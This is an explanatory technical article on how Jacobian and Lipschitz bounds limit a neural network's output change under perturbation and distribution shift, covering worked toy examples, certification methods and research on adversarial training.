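# Jacobian bounds on how a neural network's output changes under perturbation and distribution shift

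## What does a Jacobian bound say about a shifted input?

A Jacobian bound limits how far a neural network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Researchers use these bounds to study how networks respond to small disturbances and to data unlike their training data.

Suppose someone has trained a network and checked its outputs on a set of inputs. In use, the network will receive inputs outside that set, some of them a distance r from the nearest checked one. These can't all be checked beforehand, because nobody has the future inputs in advance and there are infinitely many possible ones. A useful statement about the output therefore has to cover every input within r of a checked one.

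*Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, an aviation patent by Zakrzewski from around 2000, gives about the simplest answer. Its neural network replaces a look-up table that converts, for example, three coefficients describing the fuel surface in an aircraft's tank into a quantity of fuel. Zakrzewski divides the permitted range of inputs into rectangular cells, evaluates the network at the corners, and uses an upper bound K on the output's rate of change to limit the output between them. With a single input and two neighbouring test points a distance d apart, with outputs u and v, the output between the points stays between (u + v)/2 − Kd/2 and (u + v)/2 + Kd/2, so halving d halves the distance between these limits. The limits hold at every input in the permitted range, and calculating them requires no knowledge of how the network was trained.

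Such a grid is practical for a fuel gauge with three inputs. But a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs, and even two test values per pixel would give the grid 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. The checked inputs for such a network are therefore far apart, so the bound depends heavily on K and on the distance from a checked input.

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a network receives in use, as when new inputs come from a different source. For example, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on USPS, another such collection. Extending a bound on single inputs to a whole shifted distribution requires a measure of distance between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance.

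### Networks, Jacobians and norms

A network is a function f that takes a vector x of n numbers, such as pixel values, and returns a vector of m numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive. The activations of a hidden layer, meaning any layer before the last, are the network's features. In a classifier, the last layer produces logits, one score per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

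A linear region is a set of inputs that activate the same ReLU units. Within it, the network is exactly affine, meaning that it multiplies the input by one matrix and adds a constant. The slope can jump at the region's border.

The Jacobian J(x) has m rows and n columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j at the point x. In a ReLU network it is constant within each linear region. Two ways of boiling it down to a single number recur throughout the subject:

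- The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. It measures worst-case sensitivity.
- The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its square equals n times the average of ‖Jv‖² over random directions v of length 1, so it measures average sensitivity.

The spectral norm of a Jacobian is the most it can stretch any input direction. It never exceeds the Frobenius norm, which, divided by the square root of the number of inputs, gives the root-mean-square stretch over random directions. Suppose a Jacobian with 784 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and maps every orthogonal direction to zero. Both norms equal 10, but a random direction is typically stretched by only about 10/√784, or 0.36, so someone who tested the network with random noise would think it very stable.

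Accuracy on the checked inputs is a poor guide to the size of either norm. Hoffman and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with and without a Jacobian penalty, a training term that discourages a large Jacobian norm. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy on the MNIST test set, 99.0% with the penalty and 98.9% without it, but the Frobenius norm was 1.1 with the penalty and 32.9 without it.

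The last definition is the Lipschitz constant of f, the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y. It is local when the pairs come only from a stated region, such as a ball around one training input. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that, for a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant on a convex region equals the largest gradient norm in that region. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extended this result to networks with several outputs and with kinks. The local constant matters because the usual global bounds get very large. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives one that grows exponentially with depth, and notes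 that the slopes near a particular input may be much smaller.

### The estimate and the guarantee

Two formulas connect the Jacobian to a shifted input x + δ. One is an estimate:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ

The other is a guarantee:

If the Jacobian J of a network f satisfies ‖J‖₂ ≤ K at every point on the straight line from x to x + δ, then ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖.

The estimate is the first-order approximation, which uses only the Jacobian at x and predicts both the direction and the size of the output change. The remainder is the difference between the predicted and true outputs. Hoffman and colleagues write the formula with its higher-order terms, then correctly limit dropping them to "sufficiently small perturbations". How small the perturbations must be depends on the network and cannot be determined from J(x).

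Under mild smoothness conditions, the mean-value inequality guarantees that if the Jacobian's norm is at most K everywhere on the straight path from the original input to the shifted one, the output changes by at most K times the distance between the two inputs. This bound doesn't give the direction of the change, but it holds for the network's true output, with no remainder term.

It is easy to slide from one to the other. Taking norms in the estimate gives

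‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≈ ‖J(x)δ‖ ≤ ‖J(x)‖₂‖δ‖.

The "≤" in that line is valid, but it bounds the estimated change in the output, not the actual change. Without the middle term and the "≈", the line would look just like the guarantee with K = ‖J(x)‖₂.

People also measure the Jacobian at the training points, rather than over a region, because it takes less compute. Hoffman and colleagues report that training their small digit network with an approximate Jacobian penalty takes about 1.3 times as much compute as ordinary training. Finding the largest norm over a region is much harder, because computing a local Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025). Nobody therefore expects an efficient method that works for every network.

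### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) + 4·relu(x₁ − 2)

Suppose the training input is (1, 1) and the shifted input is (3, 1), so that δ = (2, 0) and the distance is 2. At (1, 1) the third unit is inactive and the output is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. At (3, 1) it is active and the output is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, so the true change is 6.

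At the training input, the Jacobian is the row (1, 1), with norm √2. The spectral and Frobenius norms are equal because there is only one output. The estimate is 2 + (1·2 + 1·0) = 4, half the true output. Halfway along the path, at x₁ = 2, the third unit switches on and the Jacobian becomes (5, 1), with norm √26. The output rises from 2 to 3 on the first half of the path and from 3 to 8 on the second.

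| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True change in output | 8 − 2 | 6 |
| Change predicted by the estimate | (1, 1)·(2, 0) | 2 |
| Norm at the training input, times distance | √2 × 2 | 2.83 |
| Largest norm on the path, times distance | √26 × 2 | 10.2 |

The figure of 2.83 looks like a bound, but the output changes by more than twice that amount. The figure of 10.2 does hold, but it is loose, mostly because the calculation applies the steep slope to the whole path when only half of the path is that steep. Even the most damaging move of length 2 from (1, 1) changes the output by only about 6.2.

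No correction factor can make the 2.83 a reliable bound. If the 4 in the formula were 400, the output at (1, 1) would still be 2 and the Jacobian there would still be (1, 1), but the output at (3, 1) would be 404. Two networks can match on everything measurable at and around the training input and still differ by any amount at distance 2. A Jacobian measured at a training point can guarantee something about a point some distance away only if we also know how far the linear region extends or how fast the Jacobian can change. Here the nearest border is at distance 1, so up to that distance the estimate is exact and √2 is a valid K.

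The estimate can also miss in the other direction. For a move from (3, 1) back to (1, 1), it is 8 − 10 = −2, which this network cannot output because all its terms are zero or positive. The norm at the starting point gives a limit of 10.2, which holds only because the path is steepest at the start. Someone looking only at (3, 1) could not tell this case from the other one.

### Sampling more points

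Measuring the Jacobian at many inputs and taking the largest norm helps only if some of those inputs lie in the steep part. In the toy network, the norm is √2 at every training input with x₂ > 0 and x₁ between 0 and 2, so the largest norm among a million of them is still √2. Even samples spread along the path can miss the steep part.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER is a score that estimates a local Lipschitz constant from gradients at randomly sampled points. Goodfellow places a staircase function in front of a sensitive network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The network's outputs hardly change, but the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so sampled gradients are almost surely zero and CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant. Because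 a true staircase has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, Goodfellow also considers a version that replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fifth of each step, its slope is 5, and a random sample lands on it one time in five. Narrower ramps are steeper and harder to hit, so the true constant grows while the sampled one stays at zero.

Training doesn't produce staircases like this by accident, and the example isn't evidence that the steep parts of ordinary networks are this hard to find by sampling. It does show that the largest Jacobian norm found in a sample doesn't prove an upper bound.

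### The same slip in current work

The confusion also appears in published research. *Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stability score for language models, described as the largest disturbance to the model's last hidden state h that its next-word prediction can withstand. The paper starts with the estimate, marked "≈". Two equations later, it states an inequality for the true change in the output probabilities, with the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at h in place of K. The score is a chosen tolerance, set to 1 in the experiments, divided by that norm. The paper adds that the guarantee holds only "to a first-order approximation", but a first-order approximation does not guarantee a limit on the true change.

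In one of the paper's own measurements, a prompt containing a school mathematics problem scored about 49,450, with the top logit 11.29 ahead of the runner-up. These logits are linear in h, so a step of length 11.29 divided by the distance between the two words' output vectors is enough to make them equal. For 49,450 to be a safe radius, those vectors would have to be within about 0.0002 of each other, which would make them practically identical. The score is so large because softmax is nearly flat at h, where one word has almost all the probability, but that flatness ends well before the stated radius. The model's answer to that prompt was also wrong, and a small Jacobian is no evidence that an output is correct.

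A sound bound follows from Luo and colleagues' proof that softmax has Lipschitz constant ½. The probabilities can change by at most ½‖W‖₂‖Δh‖ for a disturbance Δh of any size, where W is the matrix that turns h into logits. Because this bound is the same for every prompt, it can't be used to rank prompts by stability, as Liu and colleagues wanted to do. An estimate may be good enough for ranking. Prompts that Liu and colleagues selected with the help of their score had a worst-case accuracy of 0.65 under small changes, against 0.40 for prompts selected by the model's confidence in the right answer. The score is a problem only when someone reads it as a safe radius, meaning a size below which no disturbance can change the answer.

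*DSP-Reg* (2026), a method for training networks to cope with new domains, expands the output to first order in the input and the parameters, and drops the higher-order terms by assuming "infinitesimal" perturbations. A change of domain is not infinitesimal, so the derivation can motivate the training method without bounding how much a real shift changes the output.

### Where the bounds came from

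The mathematics is much older than neural networks. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved the mean value theorem in its modern form in 1823. Under this theorem, the average slope of a smooth function of one variable between two points equals its actual slope somewhere in between. A bound on the slope therefore limits how much the function can change between those points. When a function has several outputs, there may be no single point where the equality holds for all of them, but an inequality still holds, which is enough for a bound. The Lipschitz constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician.

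Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea of penalising a neural network's input derivatives to "double backpropagation", which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought Lipschitz constants into deep learning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced adversarial examples. These are inputs that an optimiser has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. They found one close to every input they tried. Worst-case sensitivity was far greater than average sensitivity. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%.

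To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues bounded the network layer by layer. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU layer is at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, which gives the product bound. For the toy network, the two weight matrices have norms √2 and √18, so the product bound is 6, a little above the true constant of √26 ≈ 5.1. For AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time, the bounds on the eight weight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, not counting the network's normalisation layers.

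A small enough upper bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that they exist. The paper suggested penalising each layer's bound during training to reduce it.

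## When is the bound a guarantee, and when only an approximation?

The guarantee comes from adding up the Jacobian's effect along the straight line from the training input x to the shifted input x + δ. Let g(t) = f(x + tδ), so that g(0) is the output at x and g(1) is the output at x + δ. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate J(x + tδ)δ. If the Jacobian is continuous, integrating this rate gives the total change:

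f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ)δ dt

This equation is exact. The first-order approximation replaces J(x + tδ) with J(x) for every t, which assumes that the Jacobian stays constant from x to x + δ.

The norm of an integral is at most the integral of the norm, and a matrix stretches δ by at most its spectral norm. Therefore

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ ∫₀¹ ‖J(x + tδ)‖₂ dt ≤ K‖δ‖,

where K is the largest norm on the line. This is the mean-value inequality. The middle expression uses the average norm along the line, so it is tighter. Averaging the norms √2 and √26 over the two halves of the toy network's path gives a bound of 6.5, against 10.2 from the largest norm. The average is seldom practical, though, because it differs from path to path, while the largest norm over a region covers every path in it at once.

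### Networks with several outputs

The equality in the mean value theorem can fail when a function has two or more outputs. For example, as t runs from 0 to 2π, f(t) = (cos t, sin t) goes once around a circle and returns to (1, 0), so its total change is zero. The equality would require the derivative (−sin t, cos t) to be zero at some point in between, but its length is 1 everywhere.

The bound still holds over the full circle, where the output's net change is 0 and the bound is 1 × 2π. But it is useless here, because it limits how fast the output changes and doesn't account for the output turning back. Over half the circle, the output moves by 2 and the bound is π, which is much closer.

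*IB Analysis II*, a set of lecture notes, proves the inequality by reducing it to the case of one output. If v is the output change, then v·f(x + tδ) is a single number for each t, so the ordinary mean value theorem gives ‖v‖² = v·J(c)δ for some point c between x and x + δ. The right-hand side is at most ‖v‖K‖δ‖, and dividing by ‖v‖ leaves ‖v‖ ≤ K‖δ‖. Unlike the proof by integration, this one doesn't need the Jacobian to be continuous.

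A classifier changes its answer when the gap between two logits changes sign. Each gap is a single number, so the exact mean value theorem holds for it. But the location of the point c on the line between the two inputs isn't known in advance, so the gradient still has to be bounded along the whole line.

### Why the region must contain the line

The lecture notes also show what goes wrong when the region has a hole, using a function that equals 1 on the interval [1, 2] and 2 on the interval [3, 4]. Its derivative is zero on both intervals. The two-unit ReLU network 1 + relu(x − 2) − relu(x − 3) matches this function on both intervals, rising only between them. Measuring the network's Jacobian at every point of the two intervals would give K = 0, which would wrongly imply that the output never changes.

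K limits the output change per unit of distance travelled inside the region. Even if the region is in one piece, the shortest path inside it may be much longer than the straight line between two points. For example, suppose the region is a ring with a thin cut through it, and the output is the angle around the ring. Two points on opposite sides of the cut almost touch, but their outputs differ by nearly 2π. In a convex region, such as a ball around one training input, the shortest path is the straight line. Separate balls around many training inputs don't form a convex region, so a bound that holds in every ball doesn't limit the difference between outputs in two of them.

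This matters for real shifts because realistic inputs don't form a convex set. The point halfway between a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 is a faint overlay of both digits. If the checked input is an MNIST digit and the shifted input is a USPS digit, the straight line between them passes through such overlays, so K has to be valid there too, even though the network will never receive them.

### How quickly the estimate goes wrong

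With a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes, a measurement at x alone can support a guarantee. Suppose that the Jacobian is itself Lipschitz with constant M, so that ‖J(y) − J(z)‖₂ ≤ M‖y − z‖ for all y and z in a convex region. Subtracting J(x)δ from both sides of the integral equation gives the remainder:

f(x + δ) − f(x) − J(x)δ = ∫₀¹ [J(x + tδ) − J(x)]δ dt

At a fraction t of the way along the line, the bracket has norm at most Mt‖δ‖. Integrating Mt‖δ‖² from 0 to 1 bounds the remainder by M‖δ‖²/2, and so

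‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖J(x)‖₂‖δ‖ + M‖δ‖²/2.

People often mistake the first term alone for a bound. The second term accounts for how much the Jacobian may change between the original input and the perturbed one.

The second term equals K‖δ‖ when ‖δ‖ = 2K/M. If K is the Jacobian norm at x, the error at this distance may be as large as the largest change the estimate can predict, and the true output may not have moved at all. At a tenth of this distance, the error is at most a tenth of the largest change the estimate can predict there.

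The same distance appears when K is a bound for the whole region. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) compare two upper limits on a single output within distance ε of x in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*. One adds Kε to the output at x, and the other adds ‖∇f(x)‖ε + Mε²/2, where ∇f(x) is the gradient. The second limit is lower only when ε is less than 2(K − ‖∇f(x)‖)/M. This threshold is largest, at 2K/M, when the gradient at x is zero, so beyond 2K/M measuring the gradient at x never gives a lower limit than the plain Lipschitz bound.

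Entesari and Fazlyab also use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at x. Given a bound on how fast the Hessian changes, the remainder grows with ε³, which makes the resulting bound on the output tighter at short distances and looser at long ones. They compute all three output bounds and keep the lowest.

### Curvature-based certificates

A robustness certificate is a distance within which a classifier provably gives the same answer. Let m be the lead of the correct logit over a rival at x. If the gap between these two logits has Lipschitz constant K, no shift shorter than m/K can close it. A curvature-based certificate uses the gradient of the gap at x, with norm g, together with M. The gap can't close while gε + Mε²/2 < m, which gives the radius

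ε = (−g + √(g² + 2Mm)) / M.

The certificate for x is the smallest such radius over all rival classes. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) derived this closed form in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*.

For example, take a lead of 2, a gradient norm of 1 at x and a Lipschitz constant of 5. The Lipschitz certificate is 0.4. The curvature certificate is 0.78 with M = 4, almost twice as large, but it falls to 0.4 with M = 20 and 0.29 with M = 40. The curvature certificate is therefore better here only when the proven value of M, which programs compute from the network's weights, is below 20.

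The idea goes back to Singla and Feizi's *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They found the radius by numerical optimisation and tested the method on MNIST networks with sigmoid units, which are smooth. The radii below are averages over correctly classified images, for their method and for CROWN, a certificate that uses limits on slopes instead of curvature.

| Network | Training | CROWN radius | Curvature radius |
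|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 2 layers | curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 layers | ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 3 layers | curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 layers | ordinary | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 4 layers | curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

After ordinary training, two extra layers cut the curvature certificate by a factor of about 100. The computed value of M includes products of the layers' norms, so it grows quickly with depth and rises far above the true curvature. Penalising that value during training solved the problem on these small networks, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with four layers.

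Entesari and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A convolutional network trained with a curvature penalty was 61% accurate, and 50% of the test images were correctly classified and certified to a radius of 36/255. Another method, based on Lipschitz constants, reached 59% accuracy and 36% certified accuracy. The same architecture after ordinary training was 80% accurate, but none of the images were certified.

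The radius is very small. Changing a single colour value in the image by 36 of its 255 levels uses it up, as does changing all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a level each. A different camera or different lighting would change an image much more. These certificates protect against small deliberate changes, and there is no evidence in the results that they cover changes as large as those typical of a distribution shift.

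The same M can also be used to prove that a classifier is vulnerable. If the estimate predicts that a step will reverse the gap by more than the largest possible remainder, the step must succeed. On another CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues used this test to prove that 645 of the 10,000 test images had a successful attack within 36/255. Together with the certificates, this put the network's true accuracy under such attacks between 47.2% and 49.7%.

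### ReLU networks

The results that use M don't apply directly to ReLU networks. The mean-value inequality does, but applying it requires care at the borders between linear regions, where the Jacobian doesn't exist.

By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a Jacobian at almost every input, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume. A randomly chosen input will practically never be an exception, but every point on a line segment can be one, because the segment can run along a border. In the toy network, the third unit's input is exactly zero from (2, 1) to (2, 3), so there is no Jacobian anywhere on that path.

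The usual remedy is Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which at a border point contains all limits of Jacobians at nearby ordinary points and all weighted averages of those limits. On the toy network's border at x₁ = 2 (with x₂ positive), it consists of every row (a, 1) with a between 1 and 5. The norm of a weighted average of matrices can't exceed the largest of their norms, so the borders never raise K.

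For networks with kinks, Jordan and Dimakis's result in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* uses the largest norm among these generalised Jacobians. They state it for any open set, but the set must also be convex. The two-unit network above gives a counterexample for a non-convex set. Its Jacobian is zero on the open intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), but its Lipschitz constant over their union is 1.

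For a ReLU network, the inequality can also be proved directly by cutting the line wherever it enters a new linear region. The network is affine on each piece, so its output changes by at most K times the length of the piece. The lengths add up to ‖δ‖, so the total change is at most K‖δ‖. If a piece runs along a border, K must bound the Jacobian norm in the regions on either side.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which can make it compute the wrong slope for a function built from ReLUs. Jordan and Dimakis point out that 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. They also prove that such errors can occur only for a set of weights with zero volume, so a trained network is very unlikely to be affected.

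The remainder is a more serious problem, because no finite M exists. The toy network's Jacobian jumps by a norm of 4 at x₁ = 2, however close the points on either side are, so the ratio of Jacobian change to distance has no upper limit. For the shift from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the remainder is 8 − 4 = 4. For a move of length s in the same direction, the remainder is zero up to s = 1 and 4(s − 1) after that, unlike M‖δ‖²/2, which grows gradually from s = 0.

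Computing second derivatives makes this worse. A ReLU network is affine near almost every input, so its Hessian is zero there. Setting M = 0 on that basis would wrongly imply that the estimate is exact at any distance.

One solution is to compare the Jacobian at other points only with the Jacobian at x, rather than comparing all pairs of points. This gives what Entesari and colleagues call an anchored constant. They define it for smooth networks, but the derivation of the remainder bound also works with it for a ReLU network. Anchored at (1, 1), the toy network's constant is 4, because the Jacobian jumps by 4 at a distance of 1. The remainder bound is then 4 × 2²/2 = 8, twice the true value. At (1.9, 1), the border is only 0.1 away and the constant is 40. Finding the constant for a large network requires knowing where the nearby borders are and how much the Jacobian jumps at each, which is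 about as hard as bounding the norm over the region.

Another option is to use smooth units. Softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), is a rounded ReLU that gets sharper as β increases. If it replaces the toy network's third unit, M equals β wherever x₁ and x₂ are positive. At β = 10, the distance 2K/M is about 1.0. For the shift of length 2, the remainder bound is 20, while the true remainder is still almost exactly 4. Doubling β doubles the bound but hardly changes the remainder. Smoothing therefore makes a guarantee possible, but the guarantee is only useful if the network's Jacobian changes slowly.

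### How a small gradient can hide a steep surface

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the remainder directly and showed that training can make it very large. They studied adversarial training, in which each step searches for a small change to the input that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. The loss ℓ is a single number measuring how badly the network does on an input, so its Jacobian is a gradient, ∇ℓ.

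The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps up the gradient while keeping every pixel value within ε of the original. Each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so researchers would like to use only one or two.

Qin and colleagues define the local linearity measure as the largest remainder within the permitted changes:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

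For any permitted δ, adding and subtracting δᵀ∇ℓ(x) then gives

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The inequality is sound and needs no M, but finding γ exactly is as hard as finding the worst δ. Qin and colleagues searched for γ with 50 steps of PGD, which can only give a value at or below the true maximum, so their figures are estimates.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, γ was on the order of 10 after training with one or two search steps, and on the order of 0.1 after training with four or more. A loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a loss of 0.1 means about 90%. Under a strong attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy, while those trained with 4, 8 and 16 steps had about 46%. On unaltered images, all the networks scored between 84% and 88%.

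A one-step search measures the gradient at x and jumps to a single point, and training then lowers the loss at that point. Training can do this by making the loss low everywhere within ε. It can also make the gradient at x tiny, or point it in a harmless direction, while the loss still rises steeply elsewhere within ε. Both outcomes reduce the training loss equally well. In the second, called gradient obfuscation or gradient masking, |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| is small but γ is large, so anyone who looks only at the gradient will think the network is stable. A search with more steps is more likely to find the rise because it measures the gradient again after each move.

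Qin and colleagues then added γ to the training loss as a penalty, using softplus units because the method needs a smooth loss. With two search steps, accuracy under their strongest attack was 44.5%, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the penalty gave 47% accuracy at ε = 4/255, compared with 39.7% for ordinary adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36. At ε = 16/255, the penalty gave 6.1%, no better than the other methods.

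### What researchers have found since

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, later tracked the failure as it happened in a CIFAR-10 network trained with one-step attacks. Around epoch 23, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the gradients at nearby inputs stopped pointing the same way. This sudden failure is known as catastrophic overfitting, and even a single filter in a one-layer convolutional network can be enough to cause it.

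Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested whether distance matters as the remainder bound suggests. Shortening the training step from 8/255 to 7/255 raised accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 from 36% to 45%, with training stopped early in both cases. Starting the step from a random point, an earlier remedy, worked equally well. They argue that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the total change, which makes the linear estimate more accurate.

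Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, found that the remainder jumps at the moment of collapse and stays negligible throughout multi-step training. Their measurements are more convincing than their theory, which gives an upper bound on the remainder using only the gradient at x. To prove the bound, they assume that the higher-order terms are negligible, which is what they need to show. The bound fails for the toy network with 400 in place of 4. For a step of 2 in each coordinate from (1, 1), their formula gives 8, but the remainder is 400.

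In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar (2021) concluded from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity of the loss might be sufficient to avoid the collapse but is not necessary. According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an early warning of the collapse is that a few changes designed to raise the loss lower it instead, so the estimate gets even the sign of their effect wrong.

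*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient's direction at the start and end of the attack step and treats a change as a warning of collapse. Training already computes almost everything this check needs, so it adds little work. In one run, the two directions began to agree less at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the one-step and multi-step accuracies visibly separated. A collapsed network can also withstand a one-step attack of size 6/255 but fail at 2/255, so passing a test at one distance doesn't guarantee robustness at shorter ones.

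The most recent explanation, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), is that the weights drift. Pan saved a network every 100 batches through the collapse. Between two consecutive saves, the cosine between the one-step and multi-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, and accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. After the collapse, a network that the ten-step attack broke still had 86% accuracy under a three-step attack.

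Pan then moved the weights gradually from a running average of their past values to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while accuracy under the ten-step attack lost about 70% to 77% of its value. Undoing the damage would therefore barely reduce the training loss. Pan prevented the collapse in every run by using a training method designed to keep the running average robust and resetting the weights to that average whenever robustness dropped.

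## How is the Jacobian norm bounded over a whole region?

The mean-value inequality needs a number K at least as large as the Jacobian's norm at every point of a region. A region contains infinitely many points, but for a ReLU network the problem is finite, because the Jacobian depends only on which units are active. If the network has weight matrices W₁ to W_H, then

J(x) = W_H S_{H−1} W_{H−1} ⋯ S₁ W₁,

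where S_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer k and a 0 for each inactive one. Only the S matrices change with x. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ patterns of ones and zeros, and the smallest valid K is the largest norm among the patterns that occur in the region. Nobody can try them all in a large network, so most methods settle for an upper limit.

### One point, or many points

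Power iteration finds the spectral norm ‖J‖₂ of the Jacobian J at a single input. It starts from a random direction v and repeatedly replaces it with JᵀJv, rescaled to length 1. Each repetition turns v toward the direction that J stretches most, so ‖Jv‖ approaches ‖J‖₂. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) shows how to do this without writing out the matrix, which is huge for a convolutional layer. For an affine function f with matrix J, JᵀJv is the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖² with respect to v, which machine-learning libraries compute automatically.

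Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is slightly too low. The result applies only to the linear region that contains x.

In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis measured how far sampling many inputs underestimates the largest norm, using networks small enough to compute it exactly. On networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the largest sampled gradient norm was 42% below the true maximum on average. CLEVER, which extrapolates statistically from the sampled values, was 37% too low on those networks and 28% too high on networks trained on synthetic data. Sampling is still useful for checking a proven bound K, because K can't be very loose if the largest sampled norm is close to it.

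### The product bound

The product bound needs one power iteration per layer, so it scales to networks of any size. It is sound for every input as long as the power iterations have converged. It does not depend on the region, so shrinking the region never lowers it.

Scaman and Virmaux's AutoLip method generalises it to any network that a program can differentiate automatically. When a network sums several branches, the method adds their constants. A residual module, which outputs x + φ(x), therefore has a constant of at most 1 plus that of φ.

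The product is too high because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is the one the next layer responds to most. In the toy network, relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) + 4·relu(x₁ − 2), the first layer stretches the x₁ direction most and sends it to the first and third units, as (1, 0, 1). The second layer responds most to (1, 1, 4). The cosine between these directions is 5/6, so moving along x₁ changes the output by at most 5 per unit of distance, while the product bound is 6.

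This loss recurs at every layer of a deep network. Scaman and Virmaux proved that if the two directions are random and the layers are wide, the best choice of active units recovers only a fraction 1/π of the product. In the idealised case where each layer also stretches one direction far more than any other, the product for five weight matrices with four ReLU layers between them could be π⁴, or about 100, times too high.

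Their improved method, SeqLip, finds the worst pattern of active units between each pair of neighbouring weight matrices. For the toy network it gives √26 ≈ 5.1, which is exact. SeqLip can try every pattern only in layers of up to about 20 units. For larger layers it uses gradient ascent, which can miss the worst pattern, so the result is no longer a sound bound.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation uses the region to find out which units can switch. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, gave a version that limits every entry of the Jacobian:

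1. Calculate a lower and an upper limit on each unit's input over the region.
2. Fix the slope of each ReLU whose limits have the same sign, at 1 if they are positive and 0 if they are negative. The slope of any other unit can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. Starting from the output, multiply by one layer at a time and keep a lower and an upper limit on every entry of the product.
4. Take the larger absolute limit for each entry of the full Jacobian. The norm of the resulting matrix is a valid K.

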